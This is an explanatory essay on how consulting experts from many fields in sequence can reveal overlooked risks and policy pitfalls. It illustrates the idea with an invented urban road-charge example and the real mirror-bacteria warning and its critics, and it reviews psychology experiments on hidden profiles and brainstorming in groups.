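# Broad expert consultation as a way to find unexpected developments and policy pitfalls

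## What broad consultation is for, and how it differs from forecasting

Broad sequential consultation means asking experts from many fields one after another and using earlier answers to shape later questions. People use it to find what the discussion of a new technology or proposed policy has missed, such as a side effect, a misuse, or a way the plan could fail. Forecasting, by contrast, answers a question somebody has already asked, for example how many people will catch a disease or when a price will fall. Forecasters often have no chance to predict a surprise because nobody asked about it.

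The economist Thomas Schelling stated this difficulty as an "impossibility theorem" in a 1987 essay on war games, which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He wrote that a person, however careful or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Schelling was defending the games in which strategists rehearse a crisis. He granted that games motivate people and let officials try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously. But he thought the theorem, not these advantages, explained why analysis alone could not, in principle, reach the same results. A planner working alone can check every item on her list, but she cannot check for items missing from it. A second player, with other information and aims, makes moves she had not listed.

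Schelling had made a similar argument in a 1964 exchange at RAND, the American defence research institute (extracts in the blog A Horse of Peas, 2007). His analogy was a picture with a face hidden in it. The person who drew it cannot tell how hard the face is to find, because he cannot help seeing it, so he has to show the drawing to somebody else. Similarly, an expert may know the fact that matters and never mention it because it is obvious to her.

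Both arguments show that a second person can supply what the first could not list. That point carries over to interviews, although neither argument is about them and interviewees are not opponents in a game. The theorem also applies to groups, so twenty people asked in turn cannot list what would occur to none of them.

An older argument for asking widely is that it helps people correct their beliefs. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that a person can come near to knowing the whole of a subject only by hearing "persons of every variety of opinion" and studying how it looks to "every character of mind". He observed that everyone admits to being fallible in general, but few take precautions against error in any particular belief. They rely instead on the agreement of "the world", which for each person means the part of it he meets, such as his party, church or class. Mill still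 thought human judgment deserved some trust, because people can correct their mistakes. They need discussion as well as experience to do so, since few facts are clear without explanation. He concluded that the people with a right to rely on an opinion are those who have looked for objections to it.

Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgment, as they do whenever they levy a tax. He answered that acting on an opinion that has survived open challenge is quite different from shielding it against challenge. This is useful to policy-makers because it lets them act without certainty, as long as they hear objections first. But the chapter is a defence of free speech, and it makes only part of the case for consultation. Mill was concerned with opinions that some people hold and others want to silence, so his argument doesn't cover dangers that nobody has yet put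 into words. Broad consultation also seeks people with different knowledge, who may not have different opinions. A road engineer and a nurse may agree about everything in politics but know quite different things about a city.

### The same road charge, asked about in two ways

Narrow forecasting means asking for probabilities or dates on questions fixed in advance, so that someone can score the answers. In a consultation, people name issues, which are possible developments, risks or side effects of a policy.

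| | Narrow forecasting | Broad sequential consultation |
|---|---|---|
| What the question is | Fixed beforehand, the same for everyone | Open at first, then built on earlier answers |
| Who answers | People likely to judge well, specialists or not | People who know different things from those already asked |
| What comes out | A probability, a date or a quantity | A list of issues, with the reasoning behind them |
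| How to check it | Compare the answer with the outcome | See later which issues mattered, and ask whether anyone would have found them anyway |

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers who enter its centre on weekdays after seven in the morning. The council could ask thirty people for the probability that traffic in the zone will fall by at least 15 per cent in the first year, and their average answer might be 70 per cent. A year later, the council counts the cars and scores each person's forecast. After enough such questions, it knows whose judgment to rely on.

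Or the council could send out an interviewer. She asks a traffic engineer what would change in the city, and he expects many drivers to arrive just before seven to avoid the charge. She then asks the manager of a hospital inside the zone the same open question, and mentions the early drivers at the end. The manager had not thought of them, but he knows that his night staff leave at half past seven. If the day staff arrive before seven, the hospital will have to park both shifts' cars for more than half an hour, and the overflow will stand in the ambulance lane. The interviewer next visits the head of a home-care agency, who raises a different problem: she would rather stop serving housebound clients in the centre than pay the charge for every carer's car.

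The chain of events from a seven o'clock start to a blocked ambulance lane is a development path, a sequence of steps by which a technology or situation might unfold. The loss of home care is a policy pitfall, a way a policy could fail or do harm that policymakers had not considered. The time of the shift change was unshared information, something relevant that only one member of a group knows. The thirty forecasters could have predicted the traffic exactly without knowing that time, and the council would still have been surprised by the problem at the hospital.

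Research on expert judgment is divided in a similar way. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, compare three traditions. Work on judgmental forecasting typically tests individuals, often students or novices, in experiments on one stage of the task and over short or medium horizons. The other two traditions are expert elicitation, in which specialists give estimates under a set protocol, and scenario planning, in which participants work out several ways the future might go. Both rely on groups of professionals and look further ahead, and research on them consists mostly of case studies. Bolger and Wright also observe that elicitation for risk analysis has paid little attention to how people formulate the problem. Most of that work starts from a problem somebody has already defined, whereas consultation is most useful before the problem is defined.

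Broad consultation is much harder to check than forecasting. Bolger and Wright recommend error scores when the same experts repeatedly make numerical judgments of a similar kind and the outcomes arrive soon enough to be useful. For qualitative judgments, such as the interviewer's list from the city, they see little option beyond a subjective assessment of validity and coherence. They also point out that participants in scenario planning may act on what they hear, and the same problem applies to consultation. If the hospital moves its shift change and the car park never overflows, nobody can tell whether the warning was correct.

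The two practices overlap. A horizon scan is a structured search, usually by a panel, for little-known issues that may become important. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, has taken part in several. It classes them as foresight, the exploration of a range of possible futures, rather than forecasting, but its panels do give some numbers, mainly for when an issue might emerge and how urgently it needs research. The Delphi method, an anonymous expert survey in several rounds, can serve either purpose. Consultation can also give forecasters new questions. For example, the council didn't know to ask how likely the car park was to overflow until it heard from the hospital manager.

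### Carrying an answer to the next person

Broad consultation closely resembles a published method called convergent interviewing. Jepsen and Rodwell (2008), in *Convergent interviewing*, present it as a way to identify the key issues in an organisation. Bob Dick describes the procedure in detail in *Convergent interviewing*, one of the Resource papers in action research. He starts from the worry that researchers often learn what they should have asked only after collecting their data, and sometimes never learn it.

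The organisers start with the person who best represents the group they want to hear from. They then pick someone who is also representative but otherwise as different from the first as possible, then someone different from both, and so on. Each interview opens with one very broad question. For a study of road planning, Dick suggests asking what people like most and least about travelling in the area. The interviewer keeps the person talking for about an hour by nodding, pausing and repeating words, and asks specific questions only at the end.

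Interviewers work in pairs, each interviewing a different person, and then compare notes. When two accounts agree, the interviewers ask later interviewees when the shared claim does not hold. For example, if both interviewees complained about traffic at a certain junction, the interviewers ask the next person when traffic there is not a problem. When two accounts conflict, they ask later interviewees questions that might explain the disagreement. They repeat this cycle until two consecutive interviews add nothing significant.

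The order of questions within each interview matters. If the city's interviewer had opened by asking about the engineer's early drivers, the hospital manager might have spent the hour on parking and never reached the issues he would have raised himself. By leaving that question to the end, she hears those issues as well as his reaction to the engineer's.

One step in Dick's procedure is poorly suited to finding surprises. When interviewers compare notes, they are told to attend only to information that appears in more than one report. This rule helps identify a community's main concerns, but it would have excluded the home-care problem, which only one person named. Broad sequential consultation needs Dick's sequence without this rule, though the resulting list will be longer and less reliable.

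### Why asking widely might bring surprises

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no single person ever has all the knowledge an economy depends on. It exists only as "dispersed bits", incomplete and often contradictory, held by separate individuals. Hayek was writing about how resources are allocated, and he looked to prices, which let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone collecting it. The council could not have learned about the shift change from prices, so somebody had to ask. But if knowledge is as scattered as Hayek thought, forty conversations will reach very little of it, which gives the interviewer a reason for modesty.

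Some facts matter only when somebody puts them together. The information scientist Don Swanson found a well-known example in medicine. One set of articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, among other effects. Another reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. Of the 489 articles Swanson started with, only four cited work from the other set. Read together, the two sets implied that fish oil might help the patients, which nobody had proposed. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary when together they reveal something that neither reveals alone. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, cited a later controlled trial as confirmation,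 though it was small, with 32 patients. Swanson interviewed nobody, so his case is evidence that such pairs of facts exist, but not that conversation is a good way to find them.

A later question can also draw out an issue that no first question would. Suppose that each person *i*, asked alone, would name a set of issues *A*ᵢ. A questionnaire sent to everyone at once can collect at most the union of those sets, *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*ₙ. Choosing people from different fields makes the union larger, because their sets overlap less. But the blocked ambulance lane is in none of the sets, because the engineer did not know about the shifts and the manager named the problem only after hearing the engineer's answer. If this happens often, asking people in sequence can find issues that a single-round survey of any size would miss. How often it happens has to be determined from evidence, and asking in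 sequence takes longer, since each interview has to wait for the previous one.

### Reasons for doubt

Experts from different fields may still miss the same thing. Bolger and Wright discuss an analysis by Wilson which suggests that experts' judgments often depend on one another, probably because the experts share knowledge or rules of thumb. They add that such experts may also share biases like overconfidence. An engineer, a hospital manager and a lawyer can live in the same neighbourhood despite their different training, and Mill's remark about what each person calls "the world" applies to them too. CSER asks organisers to look for people who differ in geography, culture, lived experience and prior belief as well as discipline. It also warns that a diverse group can still slide into groupthink, and suggests secretly asking some participants to argue against the emerging consensus. Interviewing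 people separately keeps them from swaying each other directly, but the interviewer can still carry one person's mistake into the other interviews.

The list may also be too long to investigate. If the council's interviewer comes back with two hundred issues and the staff have time to look into ten, the important one may well be among the other hundred and ninety. Keeping only the issues that several people mentioned would again filter out the rare ones.

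Officials can also make too much of a single item. A Horse of Peas reports that in the 1964 exchange at RAND, Schelling's critic Robert Levine objected that a scenario feels more real to the people who have played it than the ones they left unexplored. He also thought officials were likely to read a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion if its wording allowed them to. A vivid interview could have the same effect. CSER advises that an exercise has probably done more harm than good if it puts the wrong question to the wrong people and then presents the results uncritically as truths.

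People may remember only the successes, because they have no reason to retell the story of a conversation that uncovered nothing. The fish-oil example has this weakness, because it doesn't include a count of the pairs of literatures that suggested something false. Bolger and Wright think assessing effectiveness is perhaps the biggest problem for expert elicitation in general, since the existing studies describe particular cases and the long horizons rule out a comparison with outcomes. Even when a consultation clearly succeeds, people can still dispute what it added. Without being consulted, the hospital manager might have read about the charge in the newspaper, thought of his car park, and written to the council himself.

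## Mirror bacteria: a danger found by asking one field after another

The city with the road charge was an invented example, but the mirror bacteria case is real. Scientists asked experts in one field after another the same question, and the answers changed what many of the scientists wanted to build.

A mirror bacterium would be an artificial cell with the same parts as an ordinary bacterium, but all in mirror-image form. Nobody has made one. Many of the molecules of life are chiral, which means they can exist in two forms that differ as a left hand differs from a right. Living things mostly use only one form of each. For example, their proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. The immune system detects bacteria through receptors that fit the shapes of bacterial molecules. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000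 Hours, James Smith, a scientist who directs a nonprofit concerned with the risks of mirror life, compared such a receptor to a right-handed glove. Mirror-image molecules would fit it badly, so a mirror bacterium might multiply in the blood without setting off the usual immune response.

Many of the viruses and predators that kill bacteria in soil and water depend on handedness too. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the later investigation, predicts in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would escape immune detection completely or almost completely. If he is right, they could infect animals and plants as well as people, and would have few natural enemies.

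### Two old warnings and a workshop

The basic danger has been in print since 1992. That year a team reported the first synthetic mirror-image protein, and chemists at Purdue University remarked that mirror organisms, if they escaped from a laboratory, would be immune to attack by normal life. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, an article for MIT Technology Review, Stephen Ornes (2026) calls this brief warning the first alarm. In 2010, Wired warned that a photosynthetic mirror microbe could obliterate life as we know it. Synthetic biologists took neither warning very seriously. David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease specialist at Stanford, told Ornes that a whole mirror microbe seemed too far beyond the progress being made, which was on single proteins.

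In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia to suggest high-risk, exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were a strong candidate. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, remembers that everybody there thought the idea was cool. Building the bacteria would be extremely difficult, but it might teach biologists something about how to design cells or how life began. Mirror cells might also produce mirror-image drugs, which could work like ordinary drugs without provoking an unwanted immune response.

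The workshop's participants came close to recognizing the danger when they considered mirror molecules as drugs. They knew that the immune system tends to overlook these molecules, and they counted this as a benefit because they were thinking about medicines, which don't multiply. According to Glass, nobody there seriously examined what would happen if something the immune system overlooked could multiply.

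The National Science Foundation then awarded a three-million-dollar grant that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", an aim quoted in Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Public funders in China and Germany also paid for work in mirror biology.

Glass now thinks the scientists worked in isolation from other fields. Chemists did not know how much progress synthetic biologists had made in building cells from scratch, and biologists did not appreciate how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. He told Ornes, "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room". He added that he may have come closest, since he works with disease-causing microbes, but he does not study how they infect their hosts. The ethicists made the group more varied than a purely technical meeting, but they could hardly weigh a risk that nobody had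 described to them.

### From one worried reader to 38 authors

Around 2016, researchers at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, were compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and someone in the biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began to fund research on biosecurity, including mirror life, by Kevin Esvelt of the MIT Media Lab. Esvelt was known for his work on gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a whole population, and he had called for safeguards almost as soon as he developed the tool. He read about how fast microbes grow, what eats them and how immune systems detect them. He became more worried as he read, but he wasn't an expert in all of these fields, so he started calling people who were.

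One night in February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman at a restaurant outside Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled. Back in California, Relman read more and then began something close to broad sequential consultation. He took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, leading scientists he knew well, and hoped each time that someone would point out a flaw, but nobody did. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes.

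Relman then worked with Szostak and other researchers to see whether anyone could make a case that mirror life would not be catastrophic. The group included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared the 2019 grant. Through late 2023 and early 2024 the effort became a formal investigation. The researchers asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would pose an existential threat if anyone built them.

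The reaction of Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, shows why it mattered to press people beyond their first answer. When he heard about mirror life in 2024, he wasn't worried, because the mammalian immune system can make antibodies against any shape, including a mirrored one. That is true, but antibodies come late in the process. The body's first line of defence has to detect an invader before it can respond properly, and the receptors that detect invaders are chiral, as are the proteins that immune cells use to grab bacteria. Smith explained to 80,000 Hours that the antibody response depends on this earlier step. After Hand looked at the steps before antibody production, he concluded that a host might carry a mirror infection without sensing it. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* lists him as an author of the Science article.

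The group also needed to know whether anyone could build such a cell. In early 2024 Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited Glass to ask whether his speciality could lead to one. Glass first thought it couldn't be real. They went through arguments and counterarguments, and he started to feel ill as he realised that much of his last 20 years' work might be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

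The scientists wrote up their findings in the second half of 2024. On 12 December (The Sainsbury Laboratory, *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*), 38 authors published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms were safe. Adamala and several others who had once wanted to make mirror organisms signed the warning.

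### What the conversations added

The case fits the idea of unshared information fairly well, although the information was spread across separate fields rather than among members of one group. Glass and his colleagues knew how people might build a cell. Immunologists knew that detection depends on handedness, but had little reason to apply this to a cell that did not exist. Ecologists knew what limits bacterial populations outdoors. Understanding how a laboratory project could lead to a worldwide infection required knowledge from all three fields, so a specialist in any one of them could see only part of the path. Relman says the picture emerged as chemists and biologists learned about one another's work and about what immunologists knew.

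Hand's first reaction suggests that inviting an immunologist to the 2019 workshop might not have been enough to reveal the danger. An immunologist with five minutes to speak might have told the synthetic biologists that antibodies can recognise anything, which would have reassured them. Somebody would still have had to ask what must happen before the body makes antibodies. The people Relman and his colleagues interviewed had a reason to go further than their first thought, because they were given a detailed argument and asked to find its weak point.

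However, consultation may deserve much less credit for the discovery. Open Philanthropy was already looking for biological catastrophes, one of its staff put mirror life on the list, and the organisation paid a scientist to investigate. Esvelt formed his suspicion largely by reading. By the time he spoke to Relman, the issue had a name and much of the argument had been worked out. If so, the conversations were a kind of peer review, and the lesson is that someone should pay people to search for disasters.

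Much of this is right. Relman began his conversations with a question about mirror cells already in mind, whereas a convergent interviewer would have opened with a broad question about the future of biology and held the specific one back until the end. The mirror case is therefore weak evidence that open interviews would have identified the danger. The chemists at Purdue had identified it 30 years earlier without interviewing anyone.

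But the funder's search is also only part of the explanation. The 1992 remark was in print for decades without changing anything, much as Swanson's articles on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome had gone unconnected. Esvelt's reading gave him a suspicion that he did not trust himself to judge. He needed people who could say whether the cell was feasible, whether the body would detect it, and whether it would survive outdoors. The conversations gave him those judgments, and they also persuaded the people who would otherwise have built the cells.

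The workshop and the funder's inquiry were both under way in 2019 and concerned the same organism. The workshop was meant to identify ideas that deserved money, while the funder was looking for what could go catastrophically wrong. They also drew on different kinds of expert, so we can't tell whether the question or the choice of experts made the difference. The funder may also have had a my-side bias, because an organisation that pays for a search for catastrophes may be too ready to believe it has found one. Coefficient Giving helps to fund Smith's nonprofit, and one of its staff co-wrote the technical report. But several of the scientists who changed their minds had a grant, a reputation or a long-held ambition to lose by doing so.

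Asking experts to refute the hypothesis was a good precaution, close to what Mill recommended, but it proves less than it might seem to. Nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, so experts who doubted the danger could offer only arguments, and the lack of a refutation partly reflects a lack of evidence. Relman also began with people he knew well. Ornes's account doesn't say how many people Relman consulted or how many, if any, remained unconvinced. The 38 signatures show that many able people found the argument strong, but not what share of those who heard it agreed.

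Smith said two things had convinced him. Leading scientists had looked for a flaw in the argument and had not found one, and he had imagined living in a world where any contact with the outdoors could be fatal. The second reason is open to Levine's complaint about vivid scenarios.

### The cost of consulting a chosen few

Nearly three years passed between the restaurant conversation and the publication in Science. During that time, as Ornes tells it, Esvelt, Relman and their colleagues took the concern directly to experts they had picked. Before they published, they briefed officials at the White House, the National Security Agency and the United Nations, among others, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass says they were trying not to blindside anybody.

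Keeping the discussion to a small circle had some advantages. Esvelt feared that someone could turn such an organism into a weapon, so publicity might do harm. And if the experts had refuted the hypothesis, a public scare would have been needless. People may also admit doubts more readily in private, especially about their own life's work.

Because the consultation was private, scientists whom nobody approached had little chance to object. A chemist working on mirror molecules for medicine could have first encountered the argument in a long report with famous names attached. Critics did not publish their own calculations until 2026. Private consultation also leaves a poor record. Later readers can see the conclusions and the recollections of the people who reached them, but cannot check the interviews to see which field raised which issue, or how often someone said the whole thing was unlikely.

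A group can reduce this drawback without publishing dangerous detail. It could, for example, keep dated notes of each interview, record who disagrees and why, and invite a few critics outside the organisers' network to read the draft.

### The case against the alarm

Andrew Ellington, who engineers synthetic organisms at the University of Texas at Austin, dissented from the start. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, published in December 2024, he said that a mirror bacterium would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He also doubted the value of raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat. More recently, he told Ornes that the danger was about number 382 on his list of potential harms to humanity. He still wants the discussion to continue, because so much is unknown that he finds the risk very difficult to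 assess.

Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, objects mainly to the timing and breadth of the proposed restrictions. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and that speculation should not decide what researchers may do now. He and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature, since the work could have medical benefits. The Science paper also estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, and it opposed creating mirror organisms but not all mirror molecules. The remaining disagreement is largely over how early in the research restrictions should begin.

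Another objection is that the immune system can already recognise both left-handed and right-handed forms of glycans, the carbohydrates found on cells. Both forms occur even in microbes that cause disease. This is a real difficulty for any claim that mirrored molecules would be invisible to the immune system. Smith answers that partial recognition may not be enough. He points to people born with a defect in a single important immune pathway. In one such disorder, which disables much of the early detection system, about 30 per cent of patients die before the age of two.

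The comparison is informative but imperfect, because the bacteria that kill these patients are natural, and many have evolved ways to live in human bodies. A mirror bacterium would lack that history. *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report from KZ24, summarises a related point from British science advisers, that the reversed structure might help a bacterium evade immunity but also disrupt some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Researchers could learn more by testing how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

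The most developed counterargument comes from ecology. In the preprint *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues (2026) used mathematical models to examine whether a few mirror cells could establish themselves among natural microbes. They concluded that widespread establishment was "highly unlikely".

Their reasoning starts with food. Some nutrients have no handedness, so natural and mirror cells can use them equally well. Others come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things constantly produce and recycle only the forms that suit natural life. Mirror cells would do worse on those forms, and the forms that suited them would hardly exist. If mirror and natural cells died at the same rate, the mirror cells would dwindle.

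Death rates may differ, however, and a simple model in the supplement by Pla-Mauri and colleagues shows why this is crucial. Natural microbes in a closed system take up a limiting nutrient at rate αₙ and die at rate δₙ. Their population grows until the free nutrient falls to δₙ/αₙ, where growth just balances death. A few mirror cells then arrive, with uptake rate αₘ and death rate δₘ. At that nutrient level they grow at the rate αₘ(δₙ/αₙ) − δₘ, so they increase only if

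αₘ/δₘ > αₙ/δₙ.

Suppose mirror cells take up the nutrient half as fast as natural cells. They die out if both kinds die at the same rate, but they spread if they die less than half as fast as natural cells. The alarmed scientists expect mirror cells to have a lower death rate because many viruses and predators would have trouble attacking them.

Six of those scientists, including Esvelt and Relman, replied in July 2026 in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”* (Agashe, Binder and colleagues, 2026). They welcomed the modelling but argued that the preprint's conclusion did not take its own results into account. In many of the models in the main text, mirror and natural cells have the same death rate. When Pla-Mauri and colleagues add a predator that eats only natural cells, mirror cells can invade. The preprint describes this as a special case that applies mainly to damaged ecosystems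 or unusually strong predation. Agashe and colleagues answer that much of the killing in surface waters, active soils and the bodies of hosts depends on handedness, so heavy losses that fall only on natural cells are normal there.

The reply is right about the mathematics, and the supplement itself says that the outcome depends on whether better survival outweighs slower growth. The verdict of "highly unlikely" needs a further assumption about real environments. But the reply has no measurements to test that assumption, because the organism doesn't exist, and it says the answer probably varies with the environment and the bacterium. That is a more limited claim than saying that mirror bacteria would be an unstoppable threat to all life. The models also concern competition among microbes, so even a convincing result would not show what happens inside an infected person.

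The ecologists did find a policy pitfall that doctors might miss. A drug that worked fairly well against mirror bacteria in a laboratory could kill more of their natural competitors in a living community of microbes, and so help the mirror bacteria spread. The preprint also shows that an interview with one ecologist may not represent the views of the field. Relman had spoken to ecologists before 2024, and other ecologists later reached a different conclusion.

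### What institutions did next

At the request of Smith's nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the US National Academies held a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. It included many of the fields that had been absent in 2019. Immunologists and environmental biologists helped to plan it alongside chemists and molecular biologists, and critics such as Ellington took part. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the views of individual speakers, not a consensus. One speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it premature to identify measures to reduce the risk. Wagstaff called for a research agenda to narrow the disagreement among experts. Bringing these fields together produced a list of questions that researchers could study, such as how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror proteins,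 but the experts did not reach agreement.

Other bodies went further. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror-life cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, and recommended a global forum to develop rules. In July RAND proposed a strategy whose aim, according to KZ24, is to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life.

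On 28 July 2026, the US administration banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, work that could make biological agents more harmful, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited work. The policy carries out an executive order on risky biology in general, so the scientists who raised the alarm can claim at most a small part of the credit. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not ban privately funded work.

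These decisions show that the warning persuaded people with money and authority. They do not independently confirm the biology, since most of the institutions relied on the same report and some had heard directly from the people who wrote it. If the restrictions hold, nobody will test the prediction in the most direct way, by making the organism.

By October 2026 there was still no binding global prohibition and no agreement on where research should stop. Adamala would stop before making mirror ribosomes, the cell's machinery for making proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop them to manufacture medicines and thinks they are still far from a living cell. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

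A restriction that began too early would also hinder work on useful molecules. The Straits Times cites etelcalcetide, a drug made almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, which doctors use to treat dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands. The article proposes scrutinizing research more closely as it approaches a self-replicating organism, while leaving scientists free to work on useful molecules. To decide where that scrutiny should start, regulators will have to consult the chemists who make such drugs as well as the immunologists who fear the bacteria.

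## Experiments on why meetings miss what one member knows

Psychologists have tested since the 1950s how well people in a room think up ideas, and since the 1980s how well they share what they know, with mostly discouraging results. Groups tend to discuss what everybody already knew, and people who have to wait for a turn to speak come up with fewer ideas than people working alone. This is a good reason to interview chemists and immunologists separately about mirror molecules instead of putting them in one room, but it doesn't settle how much each expert should hear about what the others said.

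### The candidate whose merits nobody could see alone

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked students in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate had a profile of 16 facts, such as his hobbies or his position on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated these facts beforehand. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the best candidate by the students' own standards.

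In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member read only 10 of the 16 facts about each candidate, though the four members together had all 16. Each member read all of A's negative facts but only two of his positive ones, a different two for each member. In one version, each member also read all of B's positive facts but only one of the four negative ones, a different one for each member. Each student's sheet therefore made B look better than A. Psychologists now call this arrangement a hidden profile.

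The students read their sheets and noted which candidate they preferred. They then handed the sheets in, wrote down what they remembered, and met to decide. The experimenters had warned them that other members might know things they did not.

When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of the 18 groups chose A. When members held different facts, only 18 per cent of the 38 groups did. Discussion made the bias slightly worse. In the version that favoured B, 61 per cent of the students preferred him before they talked and 75 per cent afterwards. After the meeting they remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already known, but not significantly more of his bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

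Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. In another version of the experiment, they gave half of each group reason to prefer B and the other half reason to prefer C, to prevent an easy consensus. Only 12 per cent of those groups chose A. Across both versions, seven groups chose A, and all seven happened to include at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

### Three people and two options

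A smaller case, also from Stasser and Titus, shows how this happens. Three people have to choose between A and B. Seven facts support A and four support B, all equally important.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Second person | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Third person | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

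Each person counts three facts for A against four for B. If they told one another everything, they would count seven for A against four for B and change their minds. But people in a meeting mention only some of what they know. If each person has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to only one person has a 40 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³), because any of them might mention it.

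Each person could learn four new facts about A from the other two, and on average will hear 1.6 of them. That makes 4.6 facts for A against four for B, just enough to change the decision. However, people who prefer B also tend to argue for it. If they mention A's facts only half as often, each listener hears 0.8 new facts about A on average and ends up with 3.8 for A against four for B. The group then confirms the wrong choice, even though everyone was honest and listened. The percentages are invented, but Stasser and Titus explain their result by these two biases, towards facts that many members know and towards facts that support what members already prefer.

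Repetition may make this worse, because when three people mention b1, that one reason for B can feel like three. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to allow for repetition.

### How large and how general the effect is

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies, with more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned shared facts more often than unshared ones by about two standard deviations, a very large difference. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information.

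The figure of eight may be a ratio of odds, as is common in such analyses, or a ratio of probabilities, but the effect is large either way. If fully informed groups succeed 80 per cent of the time, groups with a hidden profile succeed about a third of the time if eight is a ratio of odds, and a tenth of the time if it is a ratio of probabilities.

Inviting more people to the meeting doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to the same summary, larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of that time on shared information, but did not reliably make better decisions. Lu and colleagues also found that groups communicating by computer did no better than groups meeting face to face.

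Bringing more of the unshared facts into the discussion did help. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups again focused on shared information, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information came up.

People judge new facts partly by whether they fit the preference they already hold. Experiments suggest that, for this reason alone, almost half of groups would fail even if their members shared everything they knew. An organiser who has collected all the facts therefore still needs someone who has not yet chosen a side to weigh them.

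Some evidence suggests that dissent helps, despite the disappointing result in 1985. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose among candidates for a professorship. Groups paid more attention to unshared information when one member had come in with a different preference from the others. CSER's suggestion of secretly asking someone to argue against the consensus might not work as well, because that person would be acting, while the dissenters in this study really disagreed.

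### Waiting for a turn to speak

A consultation also needs people to think of ideas they did not have beforehand. The advertising executive Alex Osborn popularised brainstorming for this purpose. Group members were to suggest as many ideas as possible, however wild, and criticise none of them. He claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

To test such claims, psychologists compare the ideas of a group that talks together with the combined ideas of the same number of people working alone, after removing duplicates. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 earlier comparisons. People working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

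Diehl and Stroebe considered three explanations. Members of a group might leave the work to others, fear looking foolish, or lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time (production blocking).

Their first experiment tested whether people were leaving the work to others. They asked 48 schoolboys in Tübingen how to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers, and told some of them that the researchers would assess each boy's contribution individually. Four boys working together produced 32 ideas on average, of which raters judged 3 good, while four boys working alone produced 84, of which 13 were judged good. Telling the boys they would be assessed individually raised output, but not nearly enough to close this gap. The ideas were about equally original on average, so the boys working alone had more good ideas mostly because they had more ideas.

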